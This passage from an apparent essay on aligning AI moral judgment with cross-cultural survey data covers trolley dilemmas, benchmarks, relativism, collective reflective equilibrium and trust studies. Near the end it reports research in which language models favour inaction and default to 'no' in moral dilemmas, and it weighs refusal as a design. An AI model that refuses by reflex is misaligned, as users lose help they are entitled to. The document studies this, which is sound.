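*M* = *w*ₐμₐ + *w*ᵦμᵦ = 0.75 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 3.4.

Model X also averages 3.4, so it matches perfectly, although nobody in either country ever answers 3 or 4.

Separate national baselines give the model's average minus μ for each country. Model X is 0.6 above A and 1.8 below B. This shows the disagreement between the countries but not within them.

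A third method compares whole distributions of answers. Let *p*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k*, and *q*ₖ the share of the model's answers that are *k*. The distance is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the two countries combined, 65% of people answer 2 and 35% answer 6. Model X therefore has a distance of 1, the maximum, and Model Y has a distance of 0.35.

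Finally, a researcher can test whether the model falls within the range of human answers, for example the middle 95%. Here that range runs from 2 to 6, so both models pass.

| Comparison | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from population-weighted mean | 0 | −1.4 |
| Gap from country A | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Gap from country B | −1.8 | −3.2 |
| Distance from combined distribution | 1.00 | 0.35 |
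| Within the human range | Yes | Yes |

Real samples are less polarized, but an average can still misdescribe most of the people in them. The Oxford sample's averages are below the midpoint of 4 on both dimensions, but only 118 of the 282 people (42%) scored below 4 on both.

A population-weighted mean would depend heavily on the averages for India and China, and on any errors in their translations, because the two countries have more than a third of the world's population. Matching the whole distribution makes sense for a model that simulates survey respondents. It would be a strange goal for a model that gives advice, because a model that matched the combined population perfectly would have to endorse the harm when answering 35% of users and reject it when answering the rest, perhaps at random.

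Comparing models with the range of individual human scores is a very lenient test. If scores in the Oxford sample follow a bell curve, the middle 95% of people fall between about 1.3 and 6.0 on impartial beneficence, and 24 of the benchmark's 25 usable scores are within the human range for their dimension. The exception is Gemma 1.1 7B, at 6.14 on impartial beneficence. On instrumental harm, the lower limit is 0.9, below the lowest possible score, so no model could fail by rejecting instrumental harm too strongly. Most of the models still differed from the average person. Scoring within the human range is only partly reassuring, because a model with unusual views may give the same advice to millions of people, rather than to a few friends as a person would.

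All of these methods compare answers, not the reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for many of them, select the principles behind their judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators in 88% or 89% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another at a similar rate, although matching a majority is easier than matching an individual.

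Their reasons overlapped less. In cases about everyday wrongdoing, the overlap in selected principles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models. The difference is modest, and people often disagreed with one another about why an act was wrong. The three models were much more uniform than the people, with an overlap of 0.69.

### When one sample is enough

A single human baseline is enough to track how a model changes. If one version scores *m*₁, the next scores *m*₂ and the human average is *b*, the change in the gap between model and humans is (*m*₂ − *b*) − (*m*₁ − *b*) = *m*₂ − *m*₁. The baseline cancels, so it does not matter whom it represents, as long as the questions and their format stay the same.

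Using one human sample is also defensible when the gap between the model and people is very large. Gemini 1.0 Pro was at least 1.7 points above all three human averages on impartial beneficence, far more than the 0.45 points separating those averages. One sample is suitable, too, when a system serves only the population the researchers sampled. A hospital in Buenos Aires could reasonably compare its triage assistant with a representative sample of its patients, provided they answered the same questions in the same format as the assistant.

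One convenient sample is not enough to rank models by how "human" their morality is, or to show that a model whose score differs from the sample's by a few tenths of a point is out of line with people in general. It is an especially poor standard for a system used in many countries. Researchers evaluating such a system should at least report how far its score is from that of each national sample they have, how much people in that country disagree, and how much the system's score changes when the wording changes.

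## Does what people believe about sacrifice tell us what an AI system should do?

Even a perfect survey of every country would only describe what people think, but a developer has to decide what a system should say or do. David Hume pointed out that facts alone don't establish what someone ought to do. To base the decision on survey results, the developer also needs a moral premise, and somebody has to defend it.

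### The missing premise

Suppose a developer reasons as follows about an invented country, X:

1. Most people in X accept pushing the man in Footbridge.
2. An AI system used in X should treat as acceptable whatever most people in X accept.
3. Therefore, an AI system used in X should treat pushing the man as acceptable.

People who argue this way tend to leave out the second line, which is the argument's only moral premise. No survey can establish that premise. If a poll found that most people in X want AI systems to follow the majority, that would be one more fact about opinion, and the developer would still need a reason to act on it.

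As it stands, the second line is also very hard to believe. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that the Moral Machine did not ask visitors whether they would rather save members of their own ethnic group. Many people probably would, but nobody should program a car to act on that preference, however strong it is.

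The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because if pushing the man is acceptable, a bystander may do it but doesn't have to. A system that never recommended pushing him would therefore be consistent with the survey.

### If right and wrong depend on the society

Moral relativists have the most direct way to fill the gap. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman holds that an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, just as an object moves only in relation to some background. He defines a framework as a set of moral demands that a person has strong reasons to follow. On this view, if people in X share a framework that permits pushing the man, a developer has no absolute moral fact to consult instead.

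Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines this kind of relativism as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), Wong has also argued that some moralities centre on family and community and others on individual rights. On that view, someone who gives her friend $700 of the $1,000 may be living up to the first kind of morality rather than falling short of the second.

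Disagreement between countries doesn't establish relativism, because rational argument might still resolve it. Philosophers generally accept this. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, denies that disagreement undermines belief in objective moral truths, and Dogramaci (2021) criticizes Harman's argument from disagreement to relativism.

Even if relativism is true, the developer still has to find X's framework, and a survey percentage does not identify it. Chinese respondents split almost evenly on Switch, which could mean that they apply one framework differently or that they have several, and the survey cannot show which.

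Relativists also disagree about whose standards count. "Appraiser" relativists hold that a moral judgment depends on the standards of the person making it, while "agent" relativists hold that it depends on the standards of the person it is about. An engineer in California who sets a system's answers for users in Vietnam would judge by her own standards if she were an appraiser relativist. If she were an agent relativist, she would apply Vietnamese standards when a user asks what he himself should do, but it is much less clear whose standards she would apply when the system acts by itself. So only agent relativism supports following local opinion, and mainly for advice.

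The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject the view that relativism requires us to leave other societies' moral practices alone. Even if it did, a duty not to interfere would be weaker than a duty to agree, since a system could meet it by declining to give any verdict on Footbridge.

### The public's right to a say

Another reason to follow public opinion applies even if the opinion is wrong. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy, a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having had a role in shaping it. An unpopular law can still be legitimate if elected representatives passed it. But while officials are choosing between policies, public support for one is a reason to adopt it, though other reasons may outweigh it. The missing premise would then be that, other things being equal, a system should follow rules supported by the people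 subject to them.

This premise is much more plausible, but answering a survey is a poor substitute for taking part in a decision. Moral Machine visitors could not debate the rules with one another or remove whoever misused their answers. Even referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasons behind people's preferences, as Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*. A majority can also use any such procedure against a minority.

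What people support also depends on the role they are asked to take. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier study of about 2,000 responses in which 76% of participants preferred driverless cars that save the most lives. On a scale up to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected them and their families and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. Legitimacy is a reason to follow the first answer, which is about a rule for everyone. If carmakers followed the second, each car would protect its owner even when this harmed other people.

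### Opinion as fallible evidence

In their own proposal, Savulescu and colleagues also treat public opinion as fallible evidence about what is right. They start from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Their version, collective reflective equilibrium, uses the public's judgments in place of one person's.

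Researchers first screen the public's answers. They discard those that depend on mood or wording, make sure respondents understood the question and had time to think, and check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare people's answers with their behavior. Policymakers, experts and members of the public then test the remaining preferences against several ethical theories, without trying to decide which theory is true. They reject a preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. A popular preference that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy.

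Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with driverless cars, using utilitarianism, Kantianism and contractualism. Kantianism, read strictly, forbids trading some people's rights for others' good. A simplified contractualism supports the rule people would choose if they did not know which of the affected people they would be.

| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
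|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Spare people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Needs more evidence |
| Spare women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

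The method is good at ruling out prejudice, but it has trouble with the trolley cases. In Switch, six people are at risk. Someone who did not know which of them she would be would have a 5/6 chance of surviving if the man diverts the boxcar and a 1/6 chance if he does not. The contractualist therefore accepts the sacrifice, as do the utilitarian and most survey respondents. But the odds are the same in Footbridge and in Thomson's surgeon case, so two of the three theories, contractualism and utilitarianism, would apparently support cutting up the visitor for his organs.

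A utilitarian could reply that nobody would trust hospitals again, and many contractualists would reject the simplified version of their theory. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment about the surgeon would be a good reason to revise the theories. Savulescu and colleagues' version leaves the theories as they are, because it is meant to produce a policy rather than settle theoretical disputes. They admit they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a widespread intuition and others do not. Footbridge is such a case, and public opinion on it is also split.

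Much also depends on who picks the theories. The three in the table come from European and American philosophy. Adding a Confucian account of family obligations would increase support for putting relatives first, which matters for a system used in China.

The philosopher Peter Singer would give intuitions about cases no weight, because many of them come from discarded religions or from customs that once helped a group survive. He and the psychologist Joshua Greene have also argued that people refuse to push the man because of an emotional reaction, which is a poor guide to what is right. Critics reply that Singer and Greene assume such emotions are irrational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*. Savulescu and colleagues add that ethical theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose judgments also change with the wording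 of a question. That seems a sufficient reason not to exclude the public's intuitions, though it gives no reason to think they are correct.

The idea of combining human judgments with principles has wide appeal. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues report in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* that some researchers, including Awad, favour a hybrid approach in which principles constrain the use of human judgments. According to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted, Singapore has a national research programme named after collective reflective equilibrium, and AI is one of its four subjects.

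### Can disagreement be explained away?

An opinion's value as evidence depends partly on why people hold it. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths often argue that most moral disagreement would disappear if everyone knew the facts, set self-interest aside and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* notes that Doris and Plakias call explanations of disagreement like these "defusing explanations". If one of them explains a difference between two countries, a developer has less reason to build that difference into a system.

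Doris and Plakias doubt that these explanations always work. Their main example is the American South, where Nisbett and Cohen found more tolerance of violence in response to insults than in the North. In one experiment, employers across the United States received one of two letters from a job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one letter he had killed a man who taunted him about having slept with the applicant's fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a vehicle. Among the 112 replies, those from the South were more sympathetic to the killer than those from the North, but equally sympathetic to the thief. Northerners and southerners probably agree on the facts of such a case, southerners seem willing to apply their code to strangers as well as to themselves, and nothing suggests that either group reasons worse.

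According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), critics can still blame a lack of systematic reflection, and philosophers have no agreed list of the factors that distort moral judgment. In another example, closer to the trolley cases, Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful acts to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, while Mayan people in nearby towns and Western internet users did. Someone who sees no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it lacks one common reason for refusing to divert the trolley, and no mistake about the facts obviously explains that view.

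Some answers about sacrifice do have an explanation that weakens them as a guide for AI systems. The Yali's refusals, for example, seem to come from fear of revenge. A developer who based a hospital's triage rules on those refusals would be using answers to a different question, because no feud would follow a triage decision.

Relational mobility, or how easily people can replace their friends and partners, is a harder case. Awad and colleagues suggest that where it is low, people reject sacrifice partly to look trustworthy. Whether their answers should therefore count for less depends on how the pressure to look trustworthy works.

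It might make people hide their real opinions. If so, the survey has not measured their moral views, and researchers should discount or correct the answers. But visitors to the Moral Machine answered on a website, not in front of their neighbours, so deliberate concealment is probably not the main explanation.

The pressure might instead lead people to believe sincerely that sacrifice is wrong. That isn't a good reason to discount the belief, because social conditions shape the opposite belief too. If some people reject sacrifice because they live among the same people for life, others may tolerate it because they can leave. A developer who distrusts the first group's answers because of their origin should also distrust the second group's. She would then have less confidence in both, but no reason to favor either.

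Wanting to be trustworthy can also be a moral reason in itself. People have good reason to avoid a friend who would sacrifice them whenever doing so would save more people, and patients have the same reason to avoid a hospital that would. This concern applies especially to an AI system that helps decide who gets treatment, since a patient may have no choice about relying on it.

Only concealment, then, clearly justifies giving these answers less weight. Researchers could test for it by randomly assigning people to answer in private or in front of people they know. If the difference between countries with high and low relational mobility shrank when people answered in private, concealment would explain part of it. The argument from legitimacy would still apply, because people whose views can be explained away must live under the policy like everybody else.

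### The Moral Machine and the German rules

The Moral Machine's survey about driverless cars has caused a fierce dispute over using opinion data for policy. The philosopher John Harris called the project "useless" and, as Savulescu and colleagues report, was outraged by the idea that sampled preferences might decide who lives and who dies. Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), objected that the site asked about single choices, whereas a manufacturer sets a policy for all its cars. Visitors to the site preferred, on average, to spare people of high social status. Even if that were acceptable in a single crash, a fleet of cars programmed to do it would make the streets permanently more dangerous for the poor.

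LaCroix argued in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that developers misuse trolley cases when they use them to check whether a system decides correctly. Philosophers devised these cases to find out which features of a situation affect our judgments, and a case can do that without having an agreed answer.

Bigman and Gray, in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), questioned whether the site had measured people's preferences properly, since it made visitors favour one group. When they also offered the option of treating people equally, most participants took it for features such as age and sex. A visitor who thinks age should not matter may still choose the child when forced to choose someone, so his answer doesn't show that he wants a rule in favour of children. This weakens one possible defence of the site, which is that visitors who wanted equal treatment could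 have chosen at random, and the averages would have shown no preference if most had done so.

This is a serious problem for using the data in collective reflective equilibrium. Savulescu and colleagues judged the preferences robust partly because written and illustrated versions of the dilemmas gave the same results. Neither version had an option for equal treatment, so comparing them could not show the effect of leaving it out.

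Awad and colleagues claimed less than some of their critics implied. They offered the three strongest preferences, including the one for sparing the young, as "building blocks" for discussion that policymakers might reject. They wrote in 2018 that policymakers need not follow the public in giving children priority, but that those who didn't would have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car killed a child. Used this way, the data help predict how people will react to a policy but don't justify it.

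In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules strictly prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, but they allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

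The ban on considering age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences the Moral Machine measured. The commission published its rules before those results appeared, so it was not rejecting them. But its principle, that everyone has equal standing, would be no less valid if most people wanted to favour the young. Collective reflective equilibrium might well have produced a different rule, because the public, the utilitarian and probably the contractualist all favour a child over an 80-year-old.

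The commission's authority came from a government that German voters could replace, so its rules could be legitimate even if they were unpopular. An AI company that adopted the same rules for users in a hundred countries could give the same reasons for them, but it would have no comparable authority over those users.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI systems. He reasoned that people would still disagree about which theory was true, and whoever chose one would be imposing their own view on everyone else.

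The missing premise is then that a system serving people who disagree should follow principles they could all accept as fair. A Kantian and a utilitarian who will never agree about Footbridge might both accept that a hospital's AI system should leave such decisions to a doctor. Surveys can show which disagreements the principles must address, but majority support for an answer does not make it fair to impose.

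This is a better premise than majority opinion, but it is still a moral premise that not everyone will accept. Someone who is certain that pushing the man is murder may not see why she should compromise with people who would allow it. Gabriel also draws on Rawls, who was mainly concerned with citizens under shared institutions, but the users of a global AI system have no state in common. Gabriel's approach moves the argument from what is right to what is fair, where agreement may be easier to reach.

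Most tests of models' moral judgment still depend on having correct answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 (75%) compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of the reference answer. They argue that correct answers are unattainable except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree and different ways of combining their judgments give different results.

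Some datasets' labels obscure the step from what people believe to what a model should do. Clausen and colleagues examined 45 datasets for assessing models' moral judgment. Many derive from earlier datasets built largely on Reddit posts and the judgments of paid online workers. In three cases, they could not tell whether the data were supposed to describe moral opinion or set a standard. If most of these workers call an act wrong and a researcher then marks a model down for disagreeing, the researcher is assuming that the model ought to share the majority's view.

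*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting moral verdicts with predicting people's answers in mathematics. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The comparison shows why predicting a verdict is different from reasoning well. It is less helpful for identifying moral mistakes, because mathematicians can prove an answer wrong, but nobody has a comparable proof about Footbridge.

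Snoswell and colleagues would therefore test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them and treat similar cases alike, and any mistakes should be reasonable. This fits Gabriel's approach well, but the test still depends on human opinion, because someone has to judge the reasons. Kilov and colleagues asked 590 online participants, 69% of whom lived in the United States or Canada, which of two responses showed better moral reasoning. A panel from other countries might have chosen differently.

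The acceptable range also has to be wide. People are so evenly divided over Footbridge that it would be hard to call either verdict unreasonable. A model that would push the man and a model that would refuse could both pass the test, so a developer would still have to choose between them.

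## Should one standard apply in every country?

Even when reasonable people can defend either answer to Footbridge, a developer has to choose how a system will behave. The developer could hold it to the same standard in every country, but whether that is a good idea depends on how many moral questions the standard settles.

### A minimum or a complete standard

A minimum standard rules out certain harms in every country and leaves everything else open. A complete standard settles every case, so users in Hanoi and Oslo who ask the same question get the same answer. The table shows how each might apply to some questions about a hospital's AI system and one about personal advice. The entries are illustrative, and people could argue for a minimum standard that rules out more or fewer harms.

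| Question | Minimum standard | Complete standard |
|---|---|---|
| May the system take one patient's organs without consent to save five? | No, in every country | No, in every country |
| May it rank patients by ethnicity? | No, in every country | No, in every country |
| Should the last dose of a drug go to one severely ill patient or to five others? | Open | One answer for every country |
| Should local residents come before visitors from abroad? | Open | One answer for every country |
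| Should a user give her savings to a malaria charity or to a brother short of rent? | Open | One answer for every country |

Most of the arguments for a single standard support a minimum much better than they support a complete one.

### The case for a universal minimum

Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in its neighbour would let a hospital sacrifice a patient to save several others, and an AI system follows the local majority. A patient who crossed from the second country into the first could lose her protection, although nothing about her or her illness had changed. The majority's approval also cannot replace her consent, since she is the one who would die.

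Equality alone doesn't determine what the rule should be, because a system that permitted the sacrifice everywhere would also treat everyone alike. A contractualist who did not know her own place in the case might prefer to permit it, but real people usually know something about their position. An 80-year-old with heart failure can tell in advance that a rule favouring younger and healthier patients will count against her. A right not to be sacrificed protects her even if most people would vote to permit the sacrifice.

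International law already contains a minimum of this kind. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids governments from taking anyone's life arbitrarily, even in a public emergency. It also bans medical experiments on people without their free consent. The treaty binds only governments, but an AI company that borrowed from it would at least be using a standard it did not invent.

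The treaty is much more helpful for Thomson's surgeon case than for the trolley case, because governments disagree about which killings are arbitrary. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard. American leaders had authorized such a shootdown on September 11, 2001. Both countries are democracies with strong legal protections for life, but they came to opposite conclusions about a case in which the passengers' deaths would have been a side effect, as in Switch.

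The order of the trolley cases was the same in all 42 countries, which gives some further support for a single standard. A standard that let a bystander push the man but not divert the boxcar would reverse that order everywhere. But a standard that permitted the sacrifice in all three cases, or in none, would be consistent with it. About half of respondents accepted pushing the man, so there is no worldwide consensus for a ban. The shared order is a good reason to be stricter about using people as a means than about harming them as a side effect, but a developer cannot determine from it which sacrifices to permit.

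A minimum standard is also predictable. Developers can test a short list of prohibited acts before they release a system, and patients and travellers can find out what is on it. A complete standard would be predictable too, but any mistake in it would affect every country at once. That risk is smaller if the standard rules out only acts that almost nobody can defend.

### Which leaders people trust

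People may want someone who decides for them to choose differently than they would themselves. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of this, with 23,929 participants recruited in 22 countries at the end of 2020. Of its five dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic, three were about instrumental harm: giving ventilators to younger and healthier patients first, considering an early end to a lockdown, and making people carry contact-tracing devices. The other two were about impartial beneficence: whether a country should keep protective equipment or a new medicine for its own citizens, or send it wherever it would do the most good.

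In a survey, participants read a leader's argument for one side and rated the leader's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they would trust the leader's advice on other issues, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. In a separate voting task, participants chose which of two leaders would control $87.89 that other people had donated to UNICEF. The winner could keep some of the money, so the vote tested whom people trusted not to steal it.

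| Measure | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in leaders who endorsed it | 3.35 | 4.51 |
| Trust in leaders who rejected it | 4.95 | 3.98 |
| Difference | −1.60 | +0.53 |
| Share of votes for leaders who endorsed it | 28% | 60% |
| Estimated share, adjusted for voters' own policy views and background | 21% | 50% |

Leaders lost about three times as much trust by endorsing harm as they gained by endorsing impartial aid. The direction of the effect was the same in all five dilemmas, but its size varied. Only 15% of voters chose the leader who would give younger patients priority for ventilators, while leaders who endorsed harm in the other two dilemmas about harm got 29% and 40%. The impartial leader won 59% of votes on protective equipment and 61% on medicine.

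The difference between the two kinds of dilemma went in the predicted direction in every country. In the survey it was smallest in Israel, South Korea and China, and largest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Part of this variation may reflect local policy. China, India, Israel, Singapore and South Korea already had compulsory contact tracing, and in these five countries together the difference was 1.13 points, compared with 2.12 overall. Leaving out the tracing dilemma raised it to 1.55.

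These country figures combine the trust lost through harm with the trust gained through impartiality, so a country could fit the pattern mainly because its people dislike harm. Everett and Colombatto describe Israel as an outlier on impartial beneficence and suggest that regional conflict may be the reason. Israel and China were also among the countries that gave strangers the least in the money survey. It is unsafe to assume that impartial leaders gain trust everywhere, especially since only one of the 22 countries is in sub-Saharan Africa and none are in Eastern Europe.

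The voting results are also less certain than the survey results. Nearly half of the participants failed a comprehension check, though including them made little difference to the results. One of the team's two planned analyses of the votes did not reach its significance threshold, but several follow-up analyses showed the same pattern as the other planned analysis.

### Trusting people who agree

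Participants might have trusted the leaders who rejected harm simply because they agreed with them. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that agreement matters a great deal to trust. Its 930 North American participants played games in which they could give a partner up to ten credits. The credits tripled, and the partner decided how many to return. Before each game, participants learned how the partner had answered a dilemma in which gas was leaking into a hospital room and the only way to spare several patients was to vent it onto a soldier.

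Participants who would vent the gas themselves rated a partner who agreed 1.22 points higher, on a five-point scale, than one who refused. Participants who would not vent it rated the partner who would 0.79 points lower. If a share *p* of a population accepts the sacrifice, the average advantage in trust for someone who endorses it is therefore

1.22*p* − 0.79(1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 39%. Most participants accepted this sacrifice, so on average they trusted the partners who endorsed it more.

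If the same figures held for Switch, where most people accept the sacrifice, a decision-maker who refused to divert the boxcar would lose trust in most countries. The figures probably don't carry over exactly. In the same team's pilot study, people on average trusted those who refused in Footbridge, but preferred those who would flood a small town to save a larger one. Still, the results give strong reason to doubt that rejecting harm always earns trust.

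The pandemic vote suggests that agreement isn't the whole explanation either. After Everett and Colombatto adjusted for voters' own policy views, leaders who endorsed harm still got only about a fifth of the votes, but the majority for impartial leaders disappeared. The survey's adjustment was weaker because it allowed for a policy's supporters trusting leaders in general more or less than others did, but not for their preferring leaders who agreed with them. Distrust of leaders who endorse harm therefore seems to go beyond disagreement, while impartial leaders may owe much of their appeal to people who share their view.

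### Advisers and robots

A chatbot that answers a user's question is more like an adviser than a political leader. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) compared human and AI advisers in four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. Participants trusted the AI advisers less, even when both gave the same advice.

One of the studies tested both halves of utilitarianism, harming some to save others and giving aid impartially. In a harm dilemma, for example, a parent had to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find a group of people in hiding. In a dilemma about impartial aid, a man could give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants trusted advisers less if they recommended harm. They also trusted advisers less if they recommended impartial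 aid, the opposite of the result for leaders. Only 22% of participants favoured impartial aid themselves. After the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending impartial aid made no significant difference to trust, but recommending harm still lowered it. Recommending harm reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI ones, possibly because people expected an AI adviser to be utilitarian.

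Another of the studies bears on predictability. Its 377 participants compared four advisers on whether a man should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing the others. One adviser always advised against the killing, and one always recommended it. A third changed from no to yes when the number of people saved rose from five to about 1,000, and a fourth changed when the person deciding was a woman. Participants most trusted the adviser who always said no and least trusted the one swayed by the person's sex. They trusted the adviser who responded to the numbers no more than the one who always recommended killing. People seem to value a firm rule, particularly one against killing. But the study tested consistency across cases, and a system with different rules in different countries could be just as consistent within each country.

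People may judge a machine more harshly for refusing to sacrifice someone when it acts than when it advises. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) asked 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot could save four miners by opening a chute to stop the train with a load of coal, but a fifth miner would fall through the chute and die. Among the Japanese students, 51% thought it was permissible for the robot to do this and 40% thought it was permissible for the man. The Americans judged the two almost the same, with 55% saying it was permissible for the robot and 57% for the man.

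The robot averaged 23.7 on a sliding scale of blame for refusing to act, and the man averaged 14.3. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report further evidence that people blame robots more than humans for inaction. However, the difference was not significant among the Americans alone in the chute study, and the pattern did not appear in an earlier Japanese study that used different methods.

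In the chute case, participants blamed the robot much more for acting (42.4) than for refusing. The gap was smaller in a case more like Switch, which the team gave only to people in Japan (36.3 for acting and 30.4 for refusing). The chute results therefore don't show that a robot can count on escaping blame by refusing, though participants didn't blame it more for refusing than for acting in either case.

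### From trust to an alignment target

A system can judge differently from most people and still resemble a decision-maker they trust. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) asked 192 people about a woman who could help either one relative or a larger number of strangers. Most participants (63%) thought she should help the relative, yet they rated her a better potential president if she helped the strangers, by 5.13 to 4.53 on a seven-point scale.

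Many of the models in the Greatest Good Benchmark rejected instrumental harm and favoured impartial aid more than people did. Participants trusted this profile most in pandemic leaders, so a developer could have a good reason not to correct it towards the human average, at least for a system that helps to make public policy.

The same profile would suit other uses less well. British participants distrusted advisers who recommended impartial aid, so a system that always told users to favour strangers would probably lose their trust. A model can also refuse to cause harm for reasons that have little to do with protecting anyone. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no". A model with that bias might refuse to push the man in Footbridge only because pushing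 him is an action, and it might refuse to catch him if he were falling for the same reason.

The pandemic dilemmas also differed from trolley cases. When a patient dies because a younger one got the ventilator, the death is not a means of saving anyone, so it is closer to the death in Switch. Compulsory tracing involves no killing. Someone could distrust a politician who would ration ventilators by age and still want a rescue robot to save four miners even if another died as a result.

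Trust is also not evidence that a decision is right. The survey measured whether leaders seemed reliable and the vote measured whether they seemed likely to steal, but an honest leader can have a bad policy on ventilators. If a developer made a system reject harm only to make it seem trustworthy, the system would be no safer for the people it affects, and they might check its decisions less carefully.

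People's trust in an adviser doesn't reliably predict whether they will follow the advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones but changed their minds just as much after advice from either. The study used everyday dilemmas about self-interest and altruism. In a later experiment, advice without any reasons was as persuasive as advice with good reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. If people respond the same way when the stakes are higher, developers cannot count on users to disregard bad advice from a system they distrust, which is a better argument for a minimum standard than any trust rating.

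### Whose standard would it be?

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned that the declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The same objection applies more strongly to a global standard for AI, because a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, would write it for people who never elected them.

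One reply to this objection is that local standards are also imposed on people. Chinese respondents were almost evenly split on Switch, so a single "Chinese" answer would override the views of about half the Chinese public. A patient whose neighbours would sacrifice her has more reason to resent their standard than a foreign one that protects her. The objection also seems to assume that everyone ought to respect other cultures, which is itself a universal principle. The Association endorsed human rights in 1999.

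The survey evidence also doesn't divide neatly into Western and non-Western values. Americans accept sacrificing some people to save others more readily than Chinese people do, so a ban on instrumental harm would conflict with American opinion at least as much as with Chinese opinion. Judging by the money survey, impartiality isn't especially Western either.

These replies work well for a short list of prohibitions but badly for a complete standard, which would have to settle how much people owe their parents and when a doctor may let one patient die to save others. There is no worldwide agreement on such questions, so the standard's writers would in practice be applying their own answers to other countries. Even a short list needs interpretation, since countries that all forbid taking organs without consent may disagree about whether a family can consent for a dying relative. Developers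 should therefore ask people in different countries to criticize a draft, and pay particular attention to those it would harm.

### The lives that refusal costs

Every refusal in Footbridge leaves five people dead instead of one. If a rule prevented 100 such sacrifices, and each would have worked, 400 more people would die. A utilitarian would think their deaths just as bad as if someone had killed them.

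Defenders of the rule often answer that real situations are uncertain. Let *r* be the probability that the five will die if nobody intervenes, and *q* the probability that the sacrifice would then save them. The expected gain in lives is 5*rq* − 1. If both probabilities are 90%, the sacrifice gains about three lives on average. If both are 40%, there is an expected loss of 0.2 lives. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for caution when an AI system predicts poorly, but a weaker one as systems improve.

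Defenders can also point out that people would lose trust in hospitals that took organs from visitors. Loss of trust is a strong argument against that practice but a much weaker one against diverting a runaway train, because few people would stop using railways if such diversions were allowed.

The best response is to keep the minimum narrow. Hospitals already refuse to kill one patient to benefit another, so an AI system that also refused would not lose any lives that hospitals now save. The minimum could leave open cases like Switch and the doctor's last dose, where more people accept the sacrifice and refusing is harder to defend. But even a narrow minimum would forbid killing one person if that really were the only way to save a million, and many people who reject the sacrifice in Footbridge would find that hard to accept. They would have to either accept the deaths or add an exception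 for catastrophes, which would make the minimum less predictable.

### Family duties and public roles

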